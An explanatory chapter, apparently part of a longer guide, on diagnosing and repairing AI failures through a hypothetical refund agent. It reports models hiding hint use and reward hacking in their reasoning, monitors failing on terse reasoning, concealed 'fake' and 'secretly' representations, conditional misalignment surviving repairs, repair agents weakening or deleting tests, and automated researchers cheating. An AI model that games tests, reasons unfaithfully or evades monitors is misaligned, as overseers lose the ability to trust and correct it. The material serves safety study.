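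Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning is not a sign of honesty. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young's 12 open-weight models had higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the grader accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. The choice of grader matters, since two grading methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases.

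The models acknowledged hints from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because Young asked each question only once without a hint, so a model that would have changed its answer anyway counts as influenced. If 3% of all answers (an invented figure) would have switched to the hinted option by chance, those switches would make up more than a quarter of the cases counted as influenced by the earlier-answer hint, because that hint rarely worked. They would make up only about 6% of the cases counted as influenced by the unauthorised-access hint.

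Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not perfectly so.

None of these percentages applies directly to the refund agent, but they suggest that the shop should use written reasoning to find possible causes, then test them by replay. If the reasoning mentions the manager's supposed approval, the shop should test that cause first, but it can't rule the cause out if the reasoning doesn't mention it. The shop should also save the reasoning as well as the reply. In a rough keyword search, Young found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases,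 while the final answer did so in only about 28.6%.

### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less useful guide to its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, than to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. After Astra finishes a task, OpenAI asks another model, called the monitor, about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI gives the monitor only the written reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

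When the monitor could see only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The main cause is that Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes almost none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in a test of health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those tests, the testers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning appeared unrelated to the change. The refund agent's remark about the damaged parcel is the same kind of failure.

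The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only actions and final answers. In the health test, this was because Astra's answers cited the patient's opinion more often. A developer that watched only the reasoning would have missed this evidence.

Although Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it is less likely to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely only on its written reasoning.

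Astra also uses a looped design, in which activations can pass through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other developers would take the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque to people. They did not claim that the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

### Explanations that ignore the model

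An explanation can look convincing and have almost nothing to do with the model. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that explained the network should have changed.

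Maps from some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. They mainly traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without any trained model. A map that outlines a bird seems to explain the answer "bird", which is probably why people trusted these methods. Other methods passed the check, including one that simply calculates how each pixel affects the answer.

Passing this check shows only that an explanation depends on the model, and the explanation may still be wrong. But the check takes little compute, and the same idea works for newer methods. Suppose a researcher disables a part of a model that supposedly causes a failure, and the failure disappears. Disabling a random part of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

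### Finding features and testing them

A language model's activations at any point are a list of thousands of numbers, and each number is usually involved in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a sarcastic tone. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

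*Circuit Tracing* introduces a method for tracing how a model's features affect one another. The method replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation built from features, then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an approximation with 30 million features.

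When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The diagram showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which promoted "Austin". The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

They used the same approach on a real failure. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model chose a famous one that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said that it could not confidently name one. The diagnosis went as follows:

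1. In a conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model to decline.
2. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features.
3. Karpathy's name activated some of these "known entity" features, although the model did not know which papers he had written.
4. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined.
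5. When they activated the same kind of feature in the question about Batson, the model invented an answer.

This explanation meets the standard for a diagnosis because it predicted that one change would remove the failure and another would produce it, and both did. It also suggests other questions that might cause the same failure. If the refund agent's model works similarly, it may be more likely to invent details about a famous brand's warranty than about an unknown brand's.

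But Lindsey and colleagues think they found only part of the mechanism, because they had to change the features by much more than their natural activity to get these effects, and some interventions failed. For example, activating "unknown name" features did not make the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

They also report that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are from the successes. The readable approximation doesn't match the original model perfectly, and the diagrams don't explain why a model attends to one part of the text rather than another. A developer diagnosing a particular failure can't choose an easier prompt, so the method may give no clear answer for most failures.

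Tracing can sometimes show that a model's written reasoning is false. In one problem, the model had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The diagram showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written working changed to fit it.

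### Concepts that a model does not mention

A method from July 2026 produces a list of words instead of a diagram. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. They measured how small changes to the activations at one layer affect the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table of numbers, *J*. For activations *h*, the lens is:

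lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's final step for turning activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens describe what the activations represent.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". During some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. This intervention is more informative than a probe that only separates test prompts from real ones, because it changed what the model did.

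In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". An auditor could follow up on such words, as players in an auditing game follow up on odd answers.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model's layers. Much of what a model does also bypasses the representations the lens finds. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked these representations, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. So if the refund agent simply recalls the wrong return deadline, the lens might show nothing unusual. A suspicious word in the lens's output is worth investigating, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

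### A diagnosis from start to finish

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on a narrow set of bad examples had made the model misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause.

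The OpenAI team first reproduced the failure and varied the conditions. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 requests in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Only training on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and it did so in every subject. For example, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

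These comparisons ruled out several explanations. The effect did not require insecure code, and further training alone did not explain it. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the bad examples did not cause it simply by erasing that training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers produced it too, even though the model received only a score and no examples to copy.

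To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared its activations before and after the harmful training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, and obtained 2.1 million of them.
2. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
3. They took the top 1,000 and added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, a technique called steering.
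4. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
5. They subtracted these features from the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour fell.
6. They read the documents that activated each feature most, to find out what it represented.

The most effective feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire. The researchers proposed that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Strengthening this imitation is an easy way to produce bad car advice, but it also produces other bad behaviour.

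The models' reasoning gave a similar clue. Some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona". Reading this would have led an investigator to roughly the right hypothesis in this case.

### How well the diagnosis holds up

Later studies support the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding individual features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and steering misaligned models brought their rate of misbehavior close to the original level. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful training, which makes it more plausible that these directions help cause the misalignment and are not just a by-product. The study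 also compared each intervention with a random one of the same size, and argues that this control is necessary.

The toxic persona is only part of the cause. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Training on different bad datasets also activated different mixtures of features, and no single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any misaligned model.

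The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four would be 140.) This reduced misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

Good health advice, though unrelated to code, mostly removed the broad misbehaviour. But at the end of the longer retraining, the model trained on it was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour also did not fully return to their original level within 180 steps. A developer who tested the model only on the 44 questions would have missed both problems.

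A developer could have tried this retraining without knowing anything about features, so the diagnosis was more useful as an early warning. The toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

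Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it without much sampling, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. The change was also prominent enough to find easily among the features. A shop that notices 20 misdirected payments in 100,000 requests has none of these advantages, and if it rents its model, it can't see the activations.

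### Tracing behaviour to training data

Wang and colleagues could find out which data mattered by training on different mixtures, because training on 6,000 examples takes little compute. Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document in its original training set. Influence functions estimate each document's effect without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that they calculate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the model's parameters, and therefore its predictions.

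For a model trained on *n* examples, the estimated change in its error on a question *q* after removing an example *z* is:

change ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(*q*) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(*q*) and *g*(*z*) are the slopes of the model's error on the question and on the example with respect to its weights. *H* describes how the slope of the error changes as the weights change, averaged over the training set. The estimate is large when the example pushed the weights in a direction that strongly affects the model's error on the question.

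Suppose a model's only weight is its estimate of how many days a refund takes. The training examples are 2, 4, 10 and 10 days, so the weight with the smallest squared error is their average, 6.5. For one of the 10-day examples, the slope is 2 × (6.5 − 10) = −7, and *H* is 2. Removing that example should therefore change the weight by about −7 / (2 × 4), or −0.875. Retraining without it lowers the weight to 5.33, a change of −1.17.

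The estimate is worse for groups of examples. To predict the effect of removing both 10-day examples, the method adds the two estimates and gets −1.75. Retraining on the remaining examples gives a weight of 3, a change of −3.5, so the prediction is only half the actual change. In a large training set, the error for one example is usually negligible, but a model may have learned the same behaviour from thousands of similar documents. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) calculates the effect of each example more accurately before adding the results. In this case it would predict −2.33, which is closer but still too small.

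The calculation also takes a very large amount of memory. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has a billion rows and a billion columns, and storing it at four bytes per entry would take four billion gigabytes. Researchers therefore use compressed approximations, which add more errors.

*Under the Influence* (2026) lists several reasons why influence functions can fail on neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where any small change to the weights increases the error, but developers rarely train models that far, and the error often stays flat or curves downward in some directions. The effect that the formula estimates is also unstable, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed can change the model more than removing one example does. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites earlier studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate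 on larger networks.

The documents on a list of influential documents are therefore also only candidate causes. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of their persona features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, which fits Wang's explanation. But to confirm that these stories created the features, someone would have to train a model without the stories and check whether emergent misalignment became weaker.

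Retraining without the suspected data is often practical when that data was added late in training. If the shop had trained its agent on 6,000 old conversations and suspected that 200 of them taught the agent to accept claims about managers, it could retrain without those 200 and replay the failed requests. For comparison, it should also retrain without 200 random conversations, because the failure rate may vary between training runs.

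### Models that people can read

All these methods try to explain a model that nobody can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build readable models instead. She points out that an explanation that always matched a black-box model would be equivalent to the model, which would then be unnecessary. If an explanation matches only 90% of the model's decisions, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which.

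Rudin also finds that, contrary to common belief, simple, readable models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consists of a modest number of meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous orders. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS may use more than 130 inputs, but a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, was about as accurate.

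Her case is strong for decisions of this kind. If the shop wants to predict fraud from a customer's account age and past orders, it should try a short list of rules before anything more complicated. A readable formula can still produce bad decisions if it rests on bad data, as Idaho's Medicaid formula did. But people could find that fault without first having to work out how the formula worked.

The argument is much weaker when the input is free text. Customers can describe a broken kettle in many ways, mention the delivery date indirectly or ask for two things at once. No short list of rules can handle these messages, repair software or answer open-ended questions nearly as well as a language model. Rudin describes readable models for images, which compare parts of a picture with examples from training, but no one has built a similarly readable replacement for a general language model.

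The shop can still apply her argument to part of the job. The language model could read the message and fill in a form with the order number, the reason for the return and the amount. An ordinary program would then take the delivery date from the order database and decide whether the refund follows the policy. The form has no field for a manager's approval, so a customer's claim to have one could not directly affect the decision. The model could still fill in a field wrongly, perhaps by recording the parcel as damaged because the customer sounded convincing, but a clerk can check a sample of forms against the messages.

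## Repairing a failure and testing the repair

The shop now knows that its refund agent approves late refunds when a customer claims that a manager has agreed to them. It could stop this in many ways, from sending such requests to a clerk to training a new model. This table lists the main repairs, roughly from the fastest and easiest to undo to the slowest and most far-reaching:

| Repair | What it changes | When to choose it | Typical side effect |
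|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Restores an earlier model, prompt or tool | The failure began with a recent change | Old failures return |
| Restrict the use | Sends some requests to a person, or refuses them | The failure is severe and affects a recognisable kind of request | More work for staff, slower answers |
| Add a filter or check | Stops bad outputs before they take effect | A program can recognise the failure | Some good outputs are stopped too |
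| Change the prompt or scaffold | The instructions, tools or order of steps | An instruction or tool caused the failure | Unrelated requests get different answers |
| Fine-tune | Many weights, through further training on chosen examples | The failure survives a better prompt, and good examples exist | Other abilities get worse |
| Edit weights | A few weights, to replace one fact | A single fact is wrong | Damage to other facts and to fluency |
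| Remove knowledge | Weights that help produce certain information | The model should not have the information at all | Related knowledge disappears, or the removed knowledge returns |
| Retrain | All the weights | Bad data or a bad objective shaped the whole model | A new model with new failures |

The shop can combine several of these repairs. On the first day, it could send every late request that mentions a manager to a clerk. It could then write a program that checks the delivery date before any payment, and stop sending these requests to the clerk once the program works. The model would still approve late refunds, but its approvals would do no harm as long as every payment goes through the program.

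OpenAI could roll back its sycophantic GPT-4o update because the previous version behaved better, but a rollback would not help here if the agent has always given way to such claims.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Editing a few weights is an attractive idea, because it promises to correct one fact and leave everything else alone. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a way of finding where a model stores a fact (causal tracing) and a way of changing it (ROME). Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe how causal tracing works:

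1. Give the model the words "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy version again, but copy in the original activations at a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. A large recovery suggests that the copied activations carry the fact.

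On average, Meng and colleagues saw the largest effects in fairly early layers, so they used ROME to change the weights there. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that these were the right layers.

Hase and colleagues then compared the two methods fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people usually edited. If location mattered, an edit to a layer should have worked best for the facts that tracing had found there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

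The researchers expected tracing to be more useful for erasing or strengthening a fact than for replacing it. But in every version of the task they tried, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Their suggested explanation is that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Similarly, if a shop's letters show the wrong delivery date, a programmer could correct it in the order database or in the program that prints the letters. Either change fixes the letters, so a successful change to the printing program doesn't show that the date was stored there.

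The study covers short English statements of fact and models that are now old. Later work on removing knowledge suggests the same conclusion, according to *LACUNA* (2026). That paper also explains that the question is hard to settle because researchers usually don't know which weights hold a fact, so they can only check one method of finding it against another. LACUNA avoids this problem by choosing the weights first and then training the information into them.

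### How well edits work in real use

Published tests of editing methods report success rates of around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tried six methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. When asked these questions in the ordinary way, the edited model answered 38.5% correctly on average. The same edits scored about as well as usual under the standard tests, so the choice of questions was not mainly responsible for the low score.

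Those tests give the model two kinds of help that no user could give it. One is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct preceding words, whatever the model produced, and checks only its prediction of the next word. If the correct answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola", the test supplies "Horacio", so a model that would have begun with another man's name can still get credit for "Coppola".

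The tests also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever comes next. Asked about the end of April Fools' Day, an edited model began with the target answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". When Yang and colleagues let the model finish its answers, one method's success rate fell from 100% to 20.2%.

An edited model can also repeat its new answer where that answer makes no sense. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes models edited to give English as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The models also answered "English" with high confidence when given the words "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

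Repeated edits do more damage. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate after 1,000 edits in a row was about 9%, and only one of the six methods exceeded 20% on any model. The average score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 21.3%. In a smaller test, each new batch of edits disrupted the earlier ones.

All three models in the study were small, and better methods may exist by now. But a shop whose prices and return deadlines change every month would do better to keep them in a database that the agent can search. Yang and colleagues didn't test methods that supply information from outside the model, though they accept that such methods may work better.

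### Whether removed knowledge returns

Unlearning is training that removes specific information from a model while trying to preserve everything else. Developers use it to remove private data and dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, but useful knowledge often disappears too. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning methods the same, and found less damage to useful knowledge in models that represented it more separately from the unwanted knowledge.

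The removed knowledge may also still be in the model's weights. To find out, researchers can remove 100 unrelated facts, train the model again on 50 of them, and ask it about the other 50. The new training could not have taught the model those facts, so if they return, they must have survived the removal. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which leading removal methods failed this kind of test, with recovery rates above 88%.

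More recent results also show that further training can undo many unlearning methods. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of further training restored nearly all of a model's performance on a test of hazardous biology, and none of the tested methods withstood it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that even harmless data that doesn't contain the removed material can bring it back, whereas a model retrained from the start without the material tends not to recover it.

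Some methods do much better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that after further training, a model treated with its method, JensUn, correctly answered only 3% of the questions about the removed facts, compared with 23% for the closest rival. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of five removed topics. Accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) found that the rebound depends on how the method updates the weights, and its best combination stayed close to a model that had never seen the data. Both teams tested their own methods, and a determined attacker might train for longer or choose better data.

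A developer that keeps control of the weights has an easier option. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* suggests saving the weight change that removed the knowledge and reapplying it after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. This doesn't help once anyone can download the model.

### Removing a failure or hiding it from the tests

A repair can pass every test while the failure remains, because the tests no longer trigger it. The clearest recent evidence is *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which found that emergent misalignment can persist under certain conditions after a short round of training on good examples that had seemed to reverse it almost completely.

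Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard test questions, but they could still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

Mixing good examples in with the bad ones had the same effect. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with a code-like prompt, and almost never without one. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. The model's answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

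These repairs also made misbehaviour less common when the cues were present, so they were still worth making. But finding no misbehaviour on the standard questions does not prove that it has gone.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the shop fine-tunes it on 500 conversations in which it refuses a customer who claims a manager's approval. It may learn to distrust the word "manager" and still give way to "head office said it was fine". Several kinds of test can expose this:

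- Put back the cues that went with the original failure, such as a code-like format or an angry customer with a damaged parcel.
- Ask for the same thing in different words, in the negative and in the middle of a longer task, and let the model finish its answer.
- Train a copy of the model a little further, on unrelated data and on part of the removed material, and then test the rest.
- Make the test look more like real use, since models may behave better when they recognise a test, as Schoen and colleagues' results suggest.

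Each test needs to check whether the repaired model gives bad answers more often than a model that never had the failure, since even that model will give one now and then. A business that rents its model usually can't train a copy to see whether the failure returns, but it can run the other tests.

### How many clean re-tests are enough

Suppose an AI system fails in a particular way on 1% of requests. After a repair, its developers test it on 100 random requests of the same kind and see no failures. If the repair did nothing, each request would still have a 99% chance of passing, so the chance that all 100 pass would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 requests, that chance would fall to about 5%.

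By the rule of three, testers need about 300 re-tests without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that a repair lowered a 1% failure rate. For a failure that affects one request in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Even then, they have evidence only that the repair lowered the rate. A repair that cut the rate from 1% to 0.5% would still pass all 300 re-tests 22% of the time.

Testing several repairs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If the shop tests five useless prompts on 100 requests each, there is a 90% chance that at least one will show no failures. With 300 requests each, the chance is 22%. The shop should therefore test whichever repair does best again on fresh requests.

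Testing a repair takes far fewer runs when the request failed often before. In the earlier replay, the agent approved a late refund in 80 of 100 runs of the same request. Without a repair, it would refuse three times in a row less than 1% of the time. Three runs are therefore a quick check of the repair on that request, but they don't show how the agent handles other customers who claim a manager's approval.

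### What a repair breaks

Suppose the shop replays 10,000 requests with and without a new prompt. The new prompt fixes 60 failures but causes 50 new ones in cases that used to work, so accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points. If the fixed failures are misquoted deadlines and the new ones are payments to the wrong person, the shop should reject the prompt despite the higher accuracy.

Even the small net gain is doubtful. Of the 110 cases that changed, 60 improved, but if improvements and regressions were equally likely, 60 or more would improve about 20% of the time. The agent also varies from run to run, so the shop should replay the same requests twice with the old prompt. If about 45 cases that were correct in the first replay go wrong in the second, most of the 50 regressions are probably ordinary variation.

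A program can check for regressions by comparing the system's decisions before and after a repair, so a person needs to read only the cases where they differ. But the sample of requests the system used to handle correctly has to be large. If a repair breaks one in 200 of these requests, a sample of 100 will include none of the broken ones about 61% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of 600.

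Regressions are common when models repair software. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models sequences of up to 20 requests to change a program. Each model's most common first failure was to carry out the request but break something that had worked before. These regressions made up 37% to 55% of first failures, though the percentages are approximate because a model assigned the causes. In 94% of the regressions the study identified, an existing test failed, so re-running the old tests would have caught them. Regressions that no test covers are missing from the count.

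### Agents that repair agents

An automatic repair system can try far more changes than an engineer can, which makes lucky results a bigger problem. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, asked how often a repaired agent succeeds because of the repair. They collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems. When they simply reran the tasks, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. Yet full reruns, even with a critic's advice, fixed at most 6.9% of the failures in up to three attempts. Most runs that avoided the original failure must therefore have failed differently.

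The researchers then replayed each run with one suspicious step changed. This fixed 20.15% of the failures, almost three times as many as the best full rerun fixed. That is good evidence for targeted repair, although about four out of five failures remained.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared repairs with plain retries from the same checkpoint. One repair raised the success rate over 120 runs from 52% to 73%, recovering 25 failures and breaking no correct runs. Because only about 62 runs were correct to begin with, the rule of three implies that the repair could still break up to 5% of correct runs. Another repair sent calculations to a calculator, which should have fixed the most common failure, but it did not clearly beat a retry. Retrying did not help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result each time.

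In July 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues introduced FlowFixer in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*. It repairs workflows that people build by connecting ready-made blocks, such as a language model, a database search and a condition. FlowFixer works as follows:

1. For each block, a model writes rules that its output should satisfy. In a travel planner, one rule might be that the itinerary stays within the budget.
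2. A program checks the recorded run against the rules and looks for the block that caused the failure, giving extra weight to early blocks because their errors can spread.
3. A model names the cause and picks a matching type of repair. A vague prompt gets stricter instructions, a format error gets a format check, and a network fault gets a retry.
4. The system checks the proposed change before running it, to see whether the blocks still fit together and whether the change addresses the cause.
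5. It runs the changed workflow on the original input. If the run fails, the system tries again until it reaches a limit.

In one case, a question-answering workflow crashed when users typed very long questions. FlowFixer added a block to check the input but didn't connect it to the next block. The check in step 4 caught the mistake, and the second attempt worked.

FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of 443 failures, compared with 59.4% for the best of six other systems. A repair counted as successful if the changed workflow ran correctly on the input that had failed before. The study doesn't count how many other inputs the repairs broke. Because the repairs involved repeated attempts, some may also have passed by luck. If a workflow fails 70% of the time and three useless changes are each tested once, there is a 66% chance that at least one will pass. Luck probably doesn't explain most of FlowFixer's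 lead, because the other systems' repairs had to run correctly too. Still, a user should test each repair on other inputs before relying on it.

An automatic repair system can make a failing test pass by changing the test. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents that weakened the checks in failing software tests or deleted the tests. A repair agent should therefore not be able to edit the tests used to check its repair.

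### Automated researchers

Repair by fine-tuning takes more thought, because someone has to invent a training method and find the data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, invented claims and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to repair a small open-weight model. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

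Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A repair's score on a benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model improves from 60% to 80%, the repair has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. A repair that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0%, while an ordinary average would give it 53%.

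The researchers checked for side effects and hidden failures in several ways:

- They rejected any repair that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
- They tested the repairs on another benchmark that the agents never saw.
- They had Petri, the auditing program described earlier, question the repaired models over several turns.
- They applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

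The leading method improved on the original model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. Its Petri results were also better for almost every failure, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The repair did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, which supports testing a repair in several ways.

The check on general abilities is fairly lenient. A repair fails only if the 95% confidence interval for the new score lies entirely below the interval for the old one. If the test had 500 questions, for example, a model's score could drop from 70% to 62% and the repair would still pass. The study also didn't measure most other abilities, such as programming.

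A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

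The conditions favored the agents. The people had up to eight hours to write down one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. So some of the agents' advantage comes from trial and error, and some from luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result does suggest that trial and error is now cheap, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

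In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 using only about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% on Petri's alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score, so that score is weaker evidence that the repair would hold elsewhere.

All of this depends on a good test for the failure. If a failure were new or too rare to measure, the agents would have nothing to work towards. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where success is hard to judge, automated research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. This kind of repair would suit the refund agent's tendency to trust claimed approvals, which is easy to test, but not its ten misdirected payments a month, because each attempted repair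 would need tens of thousands of requests to show an effect.

### A checklist before release

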